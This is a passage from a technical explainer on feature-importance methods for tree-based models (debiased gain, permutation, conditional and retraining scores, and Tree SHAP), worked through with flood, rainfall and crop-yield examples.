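Zhang and colleagues correct a trained model's scores, without changing the model, by recalculating them with validation rows, which were not used to choose the splits. Two obvious ways of doing this fail. Applying the ordinary gain formula to the validation rows brings back the expected surplus of $\sigma^2$, because the formula fits new averages to them. Keeping the leaf values from training and measuring how much the validation error falls gives a useless split a negative expected gain, a result that Zhang and colleagues credit to Zhou and Hooker, in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*. With squared error and equally many training and validation rows, this expected gain is $-\sigma^2$.

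Zhang and colleagues' formula combines the two sets of rows. For squared error it is

$$R_L\,\bar r'_L + R_R\,\bar r'_R - R\,\bar r',$$

where $R_L$, $R_R$ and $R$ are the sums of the training residuals on the left, on the right and in the whole branch, and the $\bar r'$ are the average validation residuals in the same places. A split earns credit only if the validation rows deviate in the same direction as the training rows. If the predictor is unrelated to the target within the branch, all three validation averages have the same expected value. Since $R_L + R_R = R$, the terms then cancel and the expected gain is zero.

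The first rainfall split of the river model had training sums of −24 and 24 and a gain of 576. Suppose one new day falls on each side, with residuals of −6 and 10. The corrected gain is (−24) × (−6) + 24 × 10 = 384. If the new residuals were 6 and −2, the corrected gain would be (−24) × 6 + 24 × (−2) = −192. A single split can therefore have a negative score, and the total has to include negative scores because dropping them would bring the bias back.

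For other losses, the formula divides the average slope of the validation rows by their average curvature. The expected value of this ratio depends on the number of rows used, so the method draws random samples of equal size from the left side, the right side and the whole branch. Each sample has as many rows as the smaller side.

In the simulation with the weak yes/no predictor, the corrected gain ranked that predictor first and gave the other two an average score of zero. Zhang and colleagues then tested the corrected gain on 14 real datasets with more than 30 predictors each. They kept the 10%, 20% or 30% of predictors with the highest scores, trained a new model on them and measured its accuracy. The corrected gain had an average rank of 1.43 among four scores, ahead of ordinary gain and permutation importance (2.71 each) and SHAP (3.14). The differences were statistically significant,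 but the team computed the importance scores on the training data, where permutation importance is at its weakest.

Their second method, UnbiasedGBM, builds the correction into training. In its basic form, it divides the rows into three equal parts. It uses one part to find the best cut for each predictor, another to choose the predictor, and the last to calculate the corrected gain. If that gain is zero or less, the branch stops growing. Zhang and colleagues found that using one larger validation set for both of the last two steps worked better, and they used this version in their main experiments.

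Across 60 classification datasets, with every method tuned over 100 rounds, UnbiasedGBM had an average rank of 1.72, against 2.43 for CatBoost, 2.85 for LightGBM and 3.00 for XGBoost. Most of the improvement came from using different rows to choose the cut and the predictor. Together, the results for the two repairs suggest that removing the bias need not reduce accuracy, though all 60 tasks were classification, and flow, yield and pollution models usually predict quantities.

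One of the 60 datasets, on how 779 chemicals accumulate in living organisms, is close to environmental work. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Removing a column with 224 categories raised LightGBM's AUC from 0.779 to 0.787, while removing one with 11 categories lowered it to 0.772. UnbiasedGBM reached 0.809 with all the columns, and removing the 224-category column made almost no difference.

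### Whether the main packages have adopted a repair

Random forests had corrected scores earlier, because each tree leaves out some rows and those "out-of-bag" rows can serve as test data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, use these rows to correct the gain and prove that noisy predictors receive more gain in deep trees than in shallow ones. The R function *MDIoob* calculates this score. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, describe another corrected score for forests that is almost as fast to compute as the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues point out that Zhou and Hooker's proof for forests relies on squared error, so it does not cover the other losses that boosting programs often use.

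For boosting, neither repair appears to be in the main packages as of late 2026. Both research teams have published code, but XGBoost and LightGBM still compute their built-in gain scores from training rows. Scikit-learn's release notes, *Version 1.9* (2026) and *Version 1.10* (2026), list no corrected score. An older example in its documentation, *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, warns that gain-type scores can be high for predictors with no predictive value.

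The problem also matters more to forest users as of version 1.10, whose random forests can split directly on categorical columns with up to 255 categories. From version 1.13 they will do so by default for columns stored as categories. A forest that can group 200 soil codes freely can fit noise much more easily than one that reads them as ordered numbers. XGBoost now accepts categorical columns too, although its reference for version 3.1 still marks the feature as experimental.

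### Tables that mix weather, soil and land use

The bias differs between column types, and a typical environmental table contains all of them, including continuous rainfall and temperature, a soil map with dozens or hundreds of codes, land-use classes, and a few yes/no columns such as the presence of a dam. In a small table, the bias favors the soil codes most. By the calculation above, a single cut on a useless code with $K$ classes can appear to explain about $0.64K/n$ of the noise in a table with $n$ rows. With 40 classes, that is 5% for 500 soil samples and 0.05% for 50,000 daily records. None of the experiments above used a flood or crop-yield table, so these figures are only a guide to where the bias is likely to matter.

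How the analyst stores the codes also changes the score. Giving each soil class its own yes/no column removes the free grouping but splits the credit for soil among dozens of columns, so soil may seem less important than it is. CatBoost replaces each category with a number based on the target values of its rows, which may explain its milder bias. LightGBM's *Advanced Topics* recommends `min_data_per_group` and `cat_smooth` to reduce overfitting when a table has few rows or many categories. It adds that a column with very many categories often works best as a number, or as a few numbers that describe each category. For soil, such numbers already exist, and clay content, depth and drainage rate can replace the map code.

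A simple check that works with any package is to add a shuffled copy of the soil column, which has the same classes in the same proportions but no information, and retrain the model. If the copy's gain is nearly as high as the original's, the original's score is mostly noise. Another check is to retrain without the soil column and compare the error on held-out data. If the model has to predict new places or years, the held-out rows must come from places or years that are not in the training data.

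## Permutation and retraining scores

Gain depends on the order of the splits and is calculated from the same rows used to choose them. Permutation and retraining scores avoid both problems by measuring prediction error instead. Permutation shuffles one predictor's values and keeps the model, while retraining builds a new model without that predictor.

### Shuffling one column

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001, but it works with any model because it uses only the predictions. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* gives the procedure:

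1. Compute a score $s$ for the fitted model on a table of data, such as its $R^2$.
2. Shuffle column $j$ and leave the target and all other columns alone.
3. Predict again with the same model and compute the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $K$ times, with a new shuffle each time.

The importance of predictor $j$ is the average loss of accuracy,

$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j},$$

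where $s_{k,j}$ is the score after the $k$-th shuffle. With an error measure, such as mean squared error, the importance is the average rise in error. Fisher and colleagues' model reliance can do without random shuffles by giving each row every other row's value in turn, which takes $n(n-1)$ predictions for $n$ rows.

Permutation scores correctly rank the features in the two small flood-risk trees that gain ranked wrongly. In a large table with the four cases equally common, shuffling rain gives half of the rows the wrong rain value. In tree A, a wrong rain value changes the prediction by 80 on wet soil and by 0 on dry soil, so the average squared error rises by ½ × (80² + 0²)/2 = 1,600. The same calculation for soil gives 1,600. In tree B, a wrong rain value changes the prediction by 90 on wet soil and by 10 on dry soil, so the rise is ½ × (90² + 10²)/2 = 2,050, compared with 1,600 for soil.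 Rain now ranks above soil in B and scores higher in B than in A, as it should. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found that permutation also gave the correct order for the original fever-and-cough trees.

Split order does not affect permutation scores, because two trees with the same predictions get the same scores. However, the scores do not sum to a meaningful total. Shuffling either predictor destroys their interaction, so both predictors' scores include all of it. In tree A the scores total 3,200, while the variance of the target is 1,200.

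Permutation importance varies from one random shuffle to the next. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model predicts the progression of diabetes with an $R^2$ of 0.356 on held-out patients. Over 30 shuffles, the importance of one blood measurement averaged 0.204 with a standard deviation of 0.050, and that of body mass index averaged 0.176 with a standard deviation of 0.048. A single shuffle could easily have reversed their order. Averaging 30 shuffles reduces the uncertainty in each score to about 0.009, but it does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of training and test rows. Importance also depends on the measure of accuracy. The importance of the patient's sex was clearly above zero by $R^2$ but not by percentage error.

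### Training rows or held-out rows

An analyst can compute permutation importance on either training data or held-out data, and the scores differ greatly when the model overfits. In scikit-learn's example, a random forest predicts survival on the Titanic from data that includes a column of random numbers. The forest was 100% accurate on the training rows and 81.4% accurate on the test rows. The random column ranked much higher on the training rows than on the test rows because the forest had used it to memorize training outcomes, and shuffling it disrupted those predictions.

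On held-out rows, a useless predictor has an expected permutation score of about zero, and its score is often slightly negative because shuffling the column sometimes improves the predictions by chance. This is why permutation importance on test data was much less biased than gain in Adler and Painsky's experiment with random categories. If a predictor scores well on the training rows but near zero on held-out rows, the model probably used it to overfit.

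The score still describes one particular model. A weak model may barely use a predictor that a better model would depend on, so the scikit-learn documentation recommends checking the model's accuracy on held-out data before computing importance scores.

### Rows that cannot exist

Shuffling one column also breaks its connection with the other columns. Suppose a boosted model predicts wheat yield from the temperature of the coldest night and the number of frost days. Half of the seasons stayed well above freezing and yielded 8 tonnes per hectare, while the other half had frost and yielded 4. The model starts from a prediction of 6. One tree adds or subtracts 1 depending on the coldest night, and another does the same depending on frost days.

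Shuffling the frost column gives some mild seasons twelve frost days, a combination that is not in the data and could not occur. The model predicts 6 for these seasons because one tree adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. Half of the rows are off by 2, so frost days score 2. The coldest night also scores 2. Shuffling both columns together, in the same order, gives a score of 8. If the second tree had also split on the coldest night, the model would make the same prediction for every real season, but frost days would score 0 and the coldest night would score 8.

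Here each predictor gets a quarter of the joint score. If the model relied equally on ten interchangeable columns, each would get one hundredth. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* shows the effect in a random forest that classifies breast tumors from many overlapping measurements. The forest is 97% accurate on test data, but shuffling any one measurement in the training data lowers its accuracy by at most 0.012, so someone who saw only these scores would conclude that none of the measurements matters.

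Correlation between predictors can also raise permutation scores. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, trained random forests on 200 rows in which the target was $x_1$ plus a little noise. A second predictor, $x_2$, had no effect on the target but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended almost only on $x_1$. Almost no rows had a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, so each tree's prediction there came from a leaf that extended from a populated region nearby. Some of those leaves came from the region where both predictors were high and others from the region where both were low, so the predictions changed with $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ moved many rows into this nearly empty region, which gave $x_2$ a positive score.

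### How large the distortion can be

In their main simulation, Hooker and colleagues used ten predictors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on 2,000 rows and repeated the experiment 50 times. With independent predictors, permutation importance ranked the predictors correctly for all three models. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked them above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The linear model kept the correct order. They prove that a linear model's expected score, summed over the rows, is $2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$, where $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted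 coefficient. The other predictors do not appear in this expression. They conclude that large bias requires both correlated predictors and a flexible model, a combination that is very common in practice.

In a repeat of the test with smaller coefficients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and tables of 100 to 5,000 rows, large tables removed the bias at low correlations but only reduced it at high correlations.

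None of these models was gradient-boosted. Boosted trees also cover regions without data using leaves that extend from regions with data, so the same kind of error should occur, but its size may differ.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-predictor test in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, and their results help separate two effects of correlation. If the model were the true formula, a plain shuffle of $x_1$ would raise the squared error by 2 × 1/12 = 0.1667 at any correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear model and the neural network stayed close to that value, but the forest's score rose, an error caused by bad predictions in regions without data. If the shuffle instead allows only values of $x_1$ that are plausible given $x_2$, the correct score falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332, because the restricted shuffle measures only the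 information that $x_1$ adds to the other predictors.

Shuffling can distort scores much more on real data than in simulations, but the effect depends on the model. On 506 Boston house-price records, Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of predictors. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. When only plausible values were used, the error rose by 0.72. The random forest's scores on the same records changed much less, because a tree can output only its leaf values, whereas a product term can grow without limit. For trees, impossible rows are therefore more likely to distort a ranking than to produce absurd numbers. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for scores that extrapolation has inflated, which could help an analyst decide whether to run a method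 that needs more computation.

### Why a sound score needs another model

Hooker and colleagues argue that there is "no free variable importance" because avoiding impossible rows requires at least one more model. This can be a model that predicts $x_j$ from the other predictors, which supplies plausible replacement values, or a new model of the target trained without the information in $x_j$. An earlier version of the paper, Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), made much the same case.

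A hypothetical river with two rain gauges shows what the extra model changes. Rainfall over the catchment has a variance of 100. Flow equals rainfall plus a soil moisture term with a variance of 5 and unpredictable noise with a variance of 20. Each gauge records the rainfall with its own error of variance 1, so the correlation between the gauges is 0.99. If all quantities are normally distributed, the best model gives each gauge a weight of about one half. The table shows the rise in squared error under three kinds of score.

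| Score | Gauge 1 | Gauge 2 | Both gauges | Soil moisture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffle | 50 | 50 | 199 | 10 |
| Shuffle among similar rows | 1.0 | 1.0 | 199 | 10 |
| Drop and retrain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 5 |

A model retrained without gauge 1 puts nearly all the weight on gauge 2, and its error rises only from 20.5 to 21.0. The same happens when gauge 2 is removed instead. Both gauges therefore score near zero, and soil moisture scores ten times as high as either, although rainfall accounts for far more of the flow. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) describes the same fall in importance scores for highly correlated predictors in general.

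The low scores correctly indicate that an agency could close gauge 1 if it kept gauge 2, but they don't show whether rainfall matters. Closing both gauges because both scored near zero would raise the error from 20.5 to 120. After removing one predictor, an analyst has to recalculate the remaining scores.

The plain shuffle's score of 50 measures the model's reliance on gauge 1 instead. Verdinelli and Wasserman's modified drop score is meant to undo the effect of correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for a perfect model and squared error, the plain permutation score is twice the modified score. The modified score therefore also depends on the model's predictions for combinations of feature values that the data may not contain.

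### Shuffling among similar rows

Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation for random forests in 2008. For each tree, their method uses the cut points on the other predictors to divide the rows into cells, then shuffles $x_j$ only within each cell. Frost-day counts would then move only between seasons of similar temperature. With many predictors, however, the cells must be large to contain enough rows, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that shuffling within them may still create implausible rows.

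Another approach predicts $x_j$ from the other predictors, shuffles the prediction errors among the rows, and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues first transform every column to a normal distribution, which keeps the new values within the observed range. In the ten-predictor test, this brought the scores of the linear model and the network close to the correct values, while the forest's scores varied more. The method reproduces the original distribution exactly only if a Gaussian copula describes how the predictors depend on each other. Weather and soil data may not follow one, and a poor model of the predictors brings back some of the impossible rows.

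Burk and colleagues' R package also offers a compromise between the plain and conditional scores, letting the analyst choose which columns to condition the shuffle on. Choosing no columns gives the plain score, and choosing all the others gives the conditional one. For example, shuffling temperature only within the same month would show how much temperature improves predictions once the season is known.

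Shuffling causes a related problem for predictors that change over time, as Wikle, Datta and colleagues (2022) mention in *An illustration of model agnostic explainability methods applied to environmental data*. If a table has columns for today's rain and yesterday's rain, shuffling today's values means they no longer match yesterday's rain in the next row. Their simpler alternative is to add a fixed amount to a predictor, such as one standard deviation, and measure the change in error. In a tree model, a small addition may not cross a cut point, in which case the prediction stays the same.

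### Dropping a predictor and retraining

The retraining score is also known as LOCO, for "leave one covariate out", the name used in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). On $n$ held-out rows, *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines it as

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, f_{-j}(x_{i,-j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss and $f_{-j}$ is a model trained without predictor $j$. For a linear relationship with two predictors, *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) gives its value as $\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$, where $\beta_1$ is the coefficient of the first predictor, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\rho$ its correlation with the second. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the score that the predictor would have if it were independent, and a correlation of 0.99 leaves 2%.

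With squared error, the retraining score is half the score from shuffling among similar rows, as in the river table. The retrained model replaces the missing value with its best estimate, whereas shuffling inserts a random plausible value, which adds a second error of the same size.

Retraining scores are slow to compute because a table with 200 predictors needs 200 new models, and more if the analyst repeats the training to average out chance. Training noise also affects the scores. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) tested gradient boosting on 1,000 rows with 50 correlated predictors, a tenth of which mattered. Retraining separated the useful predictors from the useless ones about as well as conditional shuffling did, but it did not give the useless ones a score of zero. It also took much longer, because conditional shuffling needed only a simple linear model for each predictor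 instead of a second boosted model.

A shortcut is to continue training the existing model without the predictor and stop early. In a simulation with 5,000 rows, this stayed accurate for boosted trees as the correlation rose, while reusing the old model without retraining increasingly overestimated the dropped predictor's importance.

Some researchers shuffle a column and then retrain the model, which keeps the number of columns the same. Hooker and colleagues compared this method with shuffling alone, using a random forest on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high after shuffling alone but quite low after retraining, probably because the data also include how warm the air feels.

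Retraining after plainly shuffling a column can make the column look important even when it adds no information about the target. Hooker and colleagues added noise columns that were correlated with the real predictors but held no extra information about the target. A test at the 5% level should have called them important in about 5% of trials. With plain shuffling before retraining, it did so far more often in many settings, especially with many noise columns. With replacement values that kept the correlations, the rate was about 5%. They therefore regard drawing plausible values and retraining as essentially the gold standard, though it takes the most computation because it needs both a model to generate the values and a retrained prediction model.

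### Groups and multi-pass shuffling

The river table suggests that near-duplicates can be handled with less computation by treating them as one predictor. Shuffling both gauges in the same order keeps their readings consistent with each other, and the group's score shows how much the model relies on rainfall. Hooker and colleagues say the most reliable check they know for predictors that compensate for each other is to remove or shuffle pairs together and then retrain the model. A pair's score can't be calculated from the single scores. In the river table, two gauges that each score 0.5 could score 1 or 100 as a pair.

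The analyst has to decide which predictors to group. Some groups are obvious, such as the yes/no columns that encode one soil map. Checking every pair among 30 predictors would take 435 runs. In a scikit-learn example on breast tumor data, the predictors are clustered by their correlations, using a threshold chosen by eye, and one column is kept from each cluster. A new forest trained on those columns was still 97% accurate. Each remaining column's score then represents its whole cluster, and a different threshold would give different clusters.

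Meteorologists often use multi-pass permutation, which doesn't require retraining the model. Chase, Harrison and colleagues (2022) explain it in *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I*, which uses several models, including gradient-boosted trees, to detect thunderstorms in satellite and radar images. Their 36 predictors are nine percentiles of each of four image types, so many are nearly the same. The single-pass test is ordinary permutation importance. The backward multi-pass test shuffles the most important predictor, leaves it shuffled, then shuffles the next, and so on. The forward version starts with all predictors shuffled and restores them in order of importance.

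Leaving a predictor shuffled while testing its near-duplicate shows more of the near-duplicate's importance, because the model can no longer rely on the first predictor instead. In the river example, shuffling gauge 2 adds 50 to the squared error when gauge 1 is intact, but 99.5 when gauge 1 is already shuffled. In the thunderstorm models, maximum vertically integrated liquid, a radar estimate of the water in a column of air, ranked first in both tests for logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. Chase and colleagues recommend using the two tests together and checking whether the leading predictors make physical sense, as this one does for lightning.

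Multi-pass shuffling can still produce impossible rows. Each pass shuffles one more column, so a late pass may give a boosted model a storm whose median brightness exceeds its maximum. The trees then combine leaves that no real image would reach together, and the scores from those passes reflect both the predictor's value and the model's behavior on storms that cannot occur.

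## How Tree SHAP divides a prediction among the predictors

Gain, permutation and retraining scores describe a model over a whole dataset. A forecaster who wants to know why a model predicted a high flood risk for one day needs a local score, and for tree models the usual choice is the SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) value. SHAP builds on a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who had won them together. In SHAP, the players are the predictors, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction.

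### Averaging over every order

If the day's measurements are hidden and then revealed one at a time, the best estimate of the model's output starts at its average prediction. Each new value changes the estimate, and that change is the credit for the predictor just revealed. Once all the values are known, the estimate equals the model's prediction, so the credits add up to the difference between that prediction and the average.

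The size of each predictor's credit depends on the order in which the predictors are revealed. Tree A from the discussion of gain predicts a flood risk of 80 when the soil is wet and the rain is heavy, and 0 otherwise. Its average prediction is 20. On a day with both conditions, revealing the wet soil first raises the estimate to 40, because half of the wet-soil cases have heavy rain. Revealing the rain then raises it to 80. Soil gets 20 and rain gets 40, but if the rain comes first, soil gets 40 and rain gets 20. Shapley's solution averages each predictor's credit over all possible orders. Tree B adds 10 to Tree A's prediction whenever the rain is heavy, and its average is 25. The table shows the averaged credits for both trees on a day with wet soil and heavy rain.

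| Tree | Order | Soil's credit | Rain's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Soil first | 20 | 40 |
| A | Rain first | 40 | 20 |
| A | **Average (SHAP value)** | **30** | **30** |
| B | Soil first | 20 | 45 |
| B | Rain first | 40 | 25 |
| B | **Average (SHAP value)** | **30** | **35** |

In tree B the two SHAP values add up to 65, the difference between the prediction of 90 and the average of 25. Rain's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35 when the model responds more strongly to rain, whereas its gain and split count both fall.

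For $M$ predictors, the SHAP value of predictor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all predictors, $S$ is a set that does not include $i$, and $f_x(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the values in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in the expected prediction from revealing $i$ after $S$. The fraction is the share of all $M!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three predictors, the fraction is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/6 for each of the two cases with one other predictor before it, and 1/3 when $i$ comes last.

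### The Saabas method uses one order

An older method, which Ando Saabas described in a 2014 blog post about random forests, skips the averaging. It follows the row down the tree and credits each split's predictor with the change in the average prediction at that split, so it uses only the order in which the tree tests the predictors. Tree A tests soil first, which gives soil 20 and rain 40. Tree B tests rain first, which gives rain 25 and soil 40. Rain's credit falls from 40 to 25 although B depends on rain more than A does, and the method wrongly ranks soil above rain in B. Gain fails on these trees for the same reason.

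Deeper trees make this worse. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) examines trees that predict a high value only if several conditions all hold, so that every condition matters equally. Suppose there are four independent conditions, each true half of the time, and the tree predicts 80 if all of them hold and 0 otherwise. When they all hold, the average prediction along the path is 5, 10, 20, 40 and finally 80. The Saabas method credits the four predictors with 5, 10, 20 and 40 from top to bottom, while each has a SHAP value of 18.75. A greedy program tends to put the strongest predictor at the top, where it gets the least credit.

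In a model with many trees, the order of the predictors varies between trees and part of the bias averages out. Lundberg and colleagues prove that for yes/no predictors the two methods agree in the limit of infinitely many fully grown trees with random splits. Boosting programs grow shallow trees and choose splits greedily, so their Saabas values only approximate the SHAP values. The Python package shap still offers Saabas values as a faster option.

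In their 2018 study, Lundberg and colleagues also showed the original version of tree A, with fever and cough, to 34 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They said that a patient with both symptoms had a risk of 80 instead of the usual 20, and asked participants to divide the 60 extra points between the symptoms. The most common answer was to divide them equally. A smaller group gave more to fever, the first split, and a still smaller group gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does. The survey covered one prediction of one small tree, so it shows only that equal division seems natural in that case.

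In a follow-up in the 2019 paper, 33 participants explained predictions for three patients from each of four small models. The symptoms' effects added up in one model and interacted in different ways in the other three. The Shapley-based methods matched the participants' consensus in all 12 cases, while the Saabas method differed clearly in several of the cases with interactions. The symptoms were independent in these examples, so the studies provide little evidence of how people would divide credit between correlated predictors, such as two rain gauges whose readings nearly always agree.

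### From a billion sets to one pass through the tree

To apply Shapley's formula, a program needs $f_x(S)$ for every set $S$. Lundberg and colleagues estimate it by sending the row down the tree. At a split on a known predictor, the row follows the branch that matches its value, but at a split on a hidden predictor, the program follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training rows that went each way. This is the default version of Tree SHAP for most models. Another version fills in the hidden values from a background dataset.

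According to Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, a guide to an explanation library, the branch weights are row counts with squared error, but with other losses they are sums of the loss curvature, the $H$ in the gain formula. In a flood classifier, a branch with ten rows at a predicted probability of 0.5 has a weight of 2.5, and one with ten rows at 0.05 has a weight of 0.475. The average prediction that the credits start from uses the same weights, so it can differ from a plain average over the training rows.

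Doing this separately for every set is far too slow. $M$ predictors form $2^M$ sets, and each pass may visit every leaf of every tree. With $T$ trees of up to $L$ leaves, the running time grows as $O(TL2^M)$. For 30 predictors, there are over a billion sets to evaluate for each row.

The fast algorithm instead goes leaf by leaf, computing each leaf's combined contribution across all the sets. A leaf with value $v$ adds to $f_x(S)$ the product of $v$ and one factor for each predictor on the path to it. If predictor $j$ is hidden, its factor is $z_j$, the share of training rows that stay on the path at the splits on $j$. If it is known, its factor is $o_j$, which is 1 if the row being explained would stay on the path at those splits and 0 otherwise. Predictors that the path never tests don't affect the leaf's contribution.

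The Shapley weight depends only on the size of a set, so the algorithm keeps one running total for each size instead of listing the sets. A path with ten predictors needs 11 totals in place of 1,024 sets. When the path reaches a split on a new predictor $j$, the algorithm divides each total for size $k$ into two parts. It multiplies the total by $z_j$ for sets without the new predictor, which stay at size $k$, and by $o_j$ for sets with it, which grow to size $k+1$. The totals are the coefficients of the polynomial $\prod_j (z_j + o_j y)$, in which the power of $y$ is the number of known predictors.

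At the leaf, the algorithm takes each predictor $i$ out of the totals in turn. This leaves the totals $W_k$ for the other predictors on the path, and the leaf adds

$$v\,(o_i - z_i)\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{k!\,(m-k-1)!}{m!}\,W_k$$

to the SHAP value of $i$, where $m$ is the number of different predictors on the path. (The published version builds the Shapley weights into the totals as it goes, with the same result.)

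Tree B is small enough to do this by hand for a day with wet soil and heavy rain. Under heavy rain, the leaf for wet soil has a value of 90 and the leaf for dry soil has a value of 10. All other leaves are zero. Every $z$ is ½.

- At the leaf of 90, the day passes both tests. To score rain, the algorithm takes rain out and is left with soil, so $W_0 = ½$ and $W_1 = 1$. Each has a weight of ½, so they sum to ¾, and the leaf adds 90 × ½ × ¾ = 33.75 to rain. It adds the same to soil.
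- At the leaf of 10, the day fails the soil test, so soil's $o$ is 0. For rain, $W_0 = ½$ and $W_1 = 0$, and the leaf adds 10 × ½ × ¼ = 1.25. For soil it adds 10 × (0 − ½) × ¾ = −3.75.

Rain's total is 35 and soil's is 30, as before.

If a path tests rain twice, the algorithm replaces the first factor with a combined one, so rain still counts as one predictor. Removing one predictor from the totals takes up to $D$ steps, where $D$ is the depth of the tree, and a path has at most $D$ predictors. The work per leaf is therefore at most proportional to $D^2$, which gives $O(TLD^2)$ for the model.

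Lundberg and colleagues needed 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 predictors. They also checked that the fast and slow algorithms gave matching results on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 predictors.

Before Tree SHAP, analysts could only estimate SHAP values from a sample of sets or orders of predictors, which was slow and left random error in the scores. For a kidney disease model with 333 predictors, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that computing scores with little random error would have taken almost two days of processor time.

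### Adding up across boosted trees

A boosted model's output is the sum of its trees' outputs. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the model's expected prediction $f_x(S)$ is the sum of the trees' expected predictions. Shapley's formula only adds, subtracts and multiplies by fixed weights, so a predictor's SHAP value for the model is also the sum of its SHAP values for the individual trees. The algorithm can therefore treat each tree separately.

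In the five-tree river model, day E had 30 mm of rain and 35% soil moisture. Trees 1, 3 and 5 raise the prediction by 6, 3 and 1.5 because of the rain, and trees 2 and 4 raise it by 4 and 2 because of the wet soil. Rainfall therefore has a SHAP value of 10.5 and soil moisture one of 6, which together account for the gap between the average of 30 and the prediction of 46.5. Unlike total gain, SHAP values are calculated from the shrunken trees that the model adds, so they do not count any pattern twice.

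SHAP values have the same units as the model's raw output. For a model of river flow trained with squared error, the units are cubic meters per second. If the analyst trained the model on the logarithm of flow, the SHAP values add on the log scale and become factors that multiply when converted back to flow.

For yes/no targets, boosting programs add up log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of a "no". According to Seldon's guide, the default version of Tree SHAP explains only this raw output. Suppose a flood classifier has an average output of −3, which is a probability of 4.7%. For one prediction, heavy rain has a SHAP value of 2 and wet soil has one of 1.5, so the output is 0.5, a probability of 62%. Adding rain's value to the average first raises the probability from 4.7% to 27%, while adding it after soil's raises the probability from 18% to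 62%. A SHAP value of 2 always multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but it has no fixed equivalent in percentage points.

### From local values to a global score

A predictor's global score is the average size of its SHAP values over many rows, ignoring their signs. Here are the values for all four cases of the two trees.

| Soil | Rain | Soil in A | Rain in A | Soil in B | Rain in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
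| Dry | Light | −10 | −10 | −10 | −15 |
| Dry | Heavy | −30 | 10 | −30 | 15 |
| Wet | Light | 10 | −30 | 10 | −35 |
| Wet | Heavy | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| **Mean absolute value** | | **20** | **20** | **20** | **25** |

The signed values in every column average zero. The mean absolute values rank the predictors correctly, with a tie in A and rain first in B.

In the second row, heavy rain gets a credit of 10 even though tree A predicts 0 on dry soil whatever the rain. The credit comes from the order in which rain is considered first, when the soil is still unknown and heavy rain makes a flood more likely. A SHAP value compares the day with the average of all days, so it does not show how the prediction would change if only the rain were different.

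The mean absolute SHAP value does not use the target, which is why the random categories in Adler and Painsky's experiment could score so highly.

Averaging also mixes the size of an effect with how often it occurs. Lundberg and colleagues trained a boosted model on health records of 14,407 Americans to predict the risk of death. Blood protein had a low mean absolute SHAP value, but high levels greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. A bar chart of global scores hides such cases. Their summary plot shows them by drawing one dot per person for each predictor, positioned by SHAP value and colored by the predictor's measured value. The same kind of plot would show flood predictors that matter only a few days a year.

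A second kind of plot shows a measurement against its SHAP value. Among people with a systolic blood pressure of 180, the SHAP value for blood pressure ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 on the model's log-hazard scale. Most of this spread came from age, because high blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk more in younger people. Vertical spread like this is a sign of interactions between predictors.

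The version of Tree SHAP that uses background data can also divide a row's error among the predictors instead of its prediction. Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They trained it on one year of records, ran it on the next three, and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the share of the error credited to one of the rooms changed visibly at that point. An agency that runs a flood model for years could plot each predictor's share of the error over time to look for a faulty or relocated rain gauge.

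### SHAP interaction values

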